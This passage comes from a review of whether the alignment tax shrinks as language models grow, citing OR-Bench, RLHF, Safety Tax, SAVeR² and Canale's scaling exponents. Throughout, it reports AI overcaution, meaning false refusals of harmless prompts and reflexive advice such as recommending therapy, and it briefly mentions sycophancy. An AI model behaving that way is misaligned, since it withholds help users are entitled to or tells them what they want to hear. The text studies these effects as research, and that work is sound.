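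The audit's OR-Bench results on model size are mixed. DeepSeek-R1's distilled 32B model had fewer false refusals than the 7B (0.13% against 0.26%) and fewer violations (15.7% against 29.7%). Qwen 2.5 72B also did better than the 7B on both measures, but the difference in violations, zero against 0.16%, is about one answer. Llama 3.3 70B had fewer false refusals than Llama 3.1 8B (0.26% against 3.67%) but more violations (4.36% against 0.46%). Al Hasan and Biswas concluded that models of the same family tend to behave alike across sizes and generations, and that post-training probably matters more than scale.

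None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of size, since Meta adjusted the safety mix to each size and other developers may do the same. Kim and Kim used pretrained models in their main experiments because developers do not disclose enough about how they align the released versions. When Kim and Kim tested released models, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with about 70% of harmful prompts. Differences that large between developers could easily hide an effect of size.

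The table summarises the direction of each result.

| Study | Sizes | What varied | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 13M–52B | Size and harmlessness share, in models that score answers | Less sensitive to the mix |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | 7B–72B | Size, family and amount of extra safety data | Earlier overcaution in Llama; stable in Qwen |
| Gupta and colleagues | 3B and 8B | Size and presence of borderline data | Smaller rise in false refusals |
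| Si and colleagues | 2B–70B | Size and reflection, at a 10% safety share | More false refusals in Llama 3 and 3.1 |
| Cui and colleagues | Released models, including Llama 3.1 405B | Everything the developers chose | No better discrimination in Llama 3; better in Llama 3.1 up to 70B |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Released models, 7B–72B | Everything the developers chose | Fewer errors of both kinds in Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek; fewer false refusals but more violations in Llama |

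## What the result implies about the alignment tax

If a larger model can avoid harmful answers with fewer needless refusals, the alignment tax may shrink as models grow, depending on what the term means. It can mean false refusals, lost capability (such as lower scores on maths or coding tests), or the data, computing power and engineering work that a developer devotes to safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, includes both lost capability and the complexity of implementing a safety technique.

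Most measurements concern capability. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

$$T = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

where *J* is the average score on harmless reasoning tasks, *θ*₀ is the model before safety training and *θ* is the model afterwards. If the score rises, the tax is zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as the general performance that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably sacrifice". That definition assumes there is always a loss, and some experiments have found none.

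### Capability loss at different sizes

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) is an early source for the idea that the alignment tax is smaller for large models. Its main experiment used no safety training, only a 4,600-word prompt placed before each test question. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, it made small models worse, apparently by confusing them, but improved the 13B and 52B models. On Lambada, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, and model size made no significant difference. Changes in the test's formatting affected Lambada scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance.

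Bai and colleagues tried a more intensive method the following year, training models of up to 52B parameters on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness. When the prompt contained no worked examples (*zero-shot* testing), this training lowered the small models' average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language, but raised the average for the 13B and 52B models. With worked examples in the prompt, the two largest models did about as well after the training as they had before it. Programming showed a similar pattern, although prompting the original code model worked slightly better than the training.

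This is the best-known evidence for a tax that shrinks with size, but it has a confounder. Bai and colleagues note that they collected almost all the feedback from conversations with 52B models, so it suited large models better than small ones, whose answers looked different. They also had more trouble keeping the training of small models stable. It is also possible that the gains don't come from safety data. Training for helpfulness could have made the large models better at following instructions, which could have hidden a loss from training for harmlessness.

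Those benchmarks would also have missed some losses of usefulness. Many of the team's earlier models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard for harmlessness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts.

The tax also depends on how far the training goes. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, repeatedly sampled answers from a 3B model, kept the ones a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the 3B model on them. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning improved and then declined. A loss in a 3B model fits the pattern Bai's team found. But if the tax grows with the amount of alignment, comparing two model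 sizes is fair only when both reach the same level of safety. The tax also depends on the method, as Lin and colleagues found that averaging the parameters from before and after training gave a better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than nearly every alternative they tried.

Large models can lose capability through safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. They compared SafeChain, a dataset of long chains of reasoning, with DirectRefusal, a dataset that pairs a short, fixed line of reasoning with a refusal.

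| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The DirectRefusal run took only ten minutes on eight GPUs, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary Qwen model it came from, which scored 40.8%. That is an enormous loss of capability for a model well above the size at which Bai's team found no tax. The recipe was crude, with no reasoning examples mixed in to preserve the skill. All three models that Huang and colleagues tested had 32B parameters, so the result doesn't reveal a trend with size, but it does show that size alone doesn't protect a model from the tax.

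Sun and colleagues applied several safety methods to reasoning models of three sizes (1.5B, 7B and 14B) and tested the models on maths, coding and general knowledge. The table gives the change in average score, in points.

| Safety method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 (supervised fine-tuning) | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.7 |
| Alpha-Align (reinforcement learning) | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.0 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning with one safety score) | −1.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
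| Their own method | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

With STAR-1 and Alpha-Align, larger models' test scores fell more, but those models also started with higher scores. The models didn't end up equally safe either, since the average safety score after STAR-1 was 78 for the smallest model and 87 for the largest. The smaller differences in test scores may be noise. One of the five tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by about 0.7 points. Still, these results don't suggest that the tax reliably falls with size, and the choice of method clearly matters a lot.

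Their own method trains on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step it compares the safety gradient *g*ₛ with the reasoning gradient *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety gradient that would make reasoning worse:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

This protects the reasoning tasks in the training set, at least for small steps, but not the model's willingness to answer borderline prompts. Before safety training, the 7B model refused an average of 5% of harmless prompts on three test sets. The version that lost only 0.7 points of capability refused 48%. Adding harmless prompts to the training brought this down to 22%. The 48% version had almost no alignment tax by the formula at the start of this section, even though the added refusals surely made it less useful.

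### How much effort a safety target takes

A smaller share of safety data is a saving in effort, and effort needs its own measure. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes one for each type of risk:

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

In the formula *B* = *aN*^*α*, *B* is the effort needed to bring a model of size *N* to a fixed safety target, *a* is a constant, and the exponent *α* sets how fast the effort grows with size. If *α* is zero, every size takes the same effort. If *α* is 1, a model ten times larger takes ten times the effort, so the effort stays the same share of a budget that grows in proportion to size. Canale therefore says that scaling helps when *α* is below 1, even if the total effort rises.

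Effort can be measured in training examples or in compute. The compute per training example is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus one.

Canale estimated compute exponents in two studies. In one, Canale reanalysed public data on Pythia models of 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained to classify text and then to resist adversarial attacks. In the other, Canale added small trainable adapters to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and counted the examples each model needed to reach a target. The intervals below are adjusted for the number of analyses in each study.

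| Target | Models | Compute exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam classifier succeed at most 10% of the time | Pythia | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| At most 10% false answers | Qwen2.5 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| At most 5% risky answers about power, survival and similar topics | Qwen2.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| At most 55% agreement with the user's stated view | Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

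Scaling helped for the first three targets. For the last, which measures sycophancy, the interval includes 1, so it is unclear whether scaling helped. Adding two more runs at 72B lowered the estimate to 0.83 but did not resolve this.

Some of the larger models' advantage comes from how the studies measured it. The smallest Pythia models went through 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest through only 5, which probably overstated the alignment tax for small models. Larger Qwen models also started much closer to the target for false answers. Before any correction, the error rate was 53% for the smallest model and 12% for the largest. When the target was instead to halve each model's error rate, the exponent was 0.57.

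The slopes are also steeper among larger models. A fit restricted to models of 7B and above, a range closer to Meta's, gives exponents of 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky ones. The interval for false answers then runs from 0.07 to 1.19, so it no longer rules out effort growing as fast as size.

None of these exponents measures the refusal tradeoff, because a spam classifier can't refuse a request and the Qwen models only chose between two answers. Canale's full protocol would also cap false refusals and lost capability, so that a model could not succeed by refusing everything, but the Qwen study did not cap refusals.

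### The same calculation for Llama 3

Meta didn't publish the shares of safety data it used, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each model trains once on a million examples of equal length, and that the 8B model needs 10% of them to be safety examples while the 70B model needs 5%.

| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Compute per example, relative to 8B | 1 | 8.75 |
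| Compute on all safety examples, relative to 8B | 1 | 4.4 |

The exponents follow from the ratio between the two sizes:

$$\alpha_{\text{examples}} = \frac{\ln(0.5)}{\ln(70/8)} \approx -0.32 \qquad \alpha_{\text{compute}} = \frac{\ln(4.375)}{\ln(70/8)} \approx 0.68$$

The 70B model needs half as many safety examples as the 8B model, but training on them takes over four times as much compute. For the compute to be equal, the 70B model would have to need only about 11,400 examples, or a share of 1.1%. In Canale's terms, scaling helps in both cases, because safety takes up a smaller fraction of the fine-tuning budget.

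Compute is probably a developer's smallest concern. If each example had 1,000 tokens, 100,000 of them would come to 100 million tokens, less than a thousandth of one percent of the 15.6 trillion on which Meta pretrained the 405B model. Writing and checking the examples takes much more effort, and finding out what needs correcting may too. In the Qwen study, evaluation took 45 to 71% of the GPU time for models of 3B and above, and Canale did not count evaluation as part of the effort. A company that releases both sizes may not save much on data, since it has to collect the full 100,000 examples for the 8B model anyway.

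Meta's scatterplot shows violations and false refusals but no capability scores. The team checked helpfulness benchmarks during safety training but did not publish the results for each data mix. The 70B model could have a better refusal tradeoff than the 8B and still lose more maths ability.

False refusals also remain a problem at 405B, at least when the model runs with Meta's separate filter. The current filter for these models, Llama Guard 3, is a fine-tuned 8B model. These are its effects on the 405B model in English, relative to the rates without the filter.

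| What the filter checks | Violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | −76% | +95% |
| Answers only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

If the 405B model alone had refused 5% of harmless prompts, the full filter would have raised that to about 10%. Checking only the answers achieved most of the reduction in violations with about a quarter of the extra refusals, perhaps because a suspicious prompt often gets a harmless answer. Some of these refusals may reflect the limits of an 8B filter, so the figures don't isolate how much the 405B model's own safety training increases false refusals. They do show that a developer who wants fewer violations than the largest Llama 3 model produces by itself still has to accept more refusals.

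### Does this amount to a shrinking tax?

The best argument that the alignment tax shrinks with model size accepts both of Meta's claims. In that case, the 70B model has fewer false refusals at the same violation rate, and its smaller share of safety data leaves more of the training mix for helpfulness. Meta's comparison is also better controlled than most. The capability gains that Bai's team found at 13B and 52B support the argument, as do Canale's exponents below 1. In a review of earlier work, Canale lists no study in which the tax grew with size.

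In the STAR-1 and Alpha-Align results, however, the capability tax did grow with model size, at least up to 14B. The advantage of size may also be limited for Meta's models, since both are larger than 4B and *aiXamine* (2026) found diminishing returns in safety beyond about that size. *aiXamine* also concluded that post-training strategy mattered more than scale. In the Barcelona experiments, more safety data made Llama 70B overcautious sooner than Llama 8B, so a developer who gave both the same data could end up with a larger tax on the larger model.

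A developer may also set a stricter safety target for a more capable model, because it can give more useful help with something dangerous. In the earlier bell-curve example, the small model refuses 6.2% of harmless prompts at a violation rate of 25%, while the large model refuses only 2.5% at the same rate. To get its violation rate down to 9%, however, the large model has to refuse 10% of harmless prompts, more than the small model does. Better discrimination means fewer false refusals at any given level of safety, but users will see fewer refusals only if the developer doesn't use the whole gain to make the model safer.
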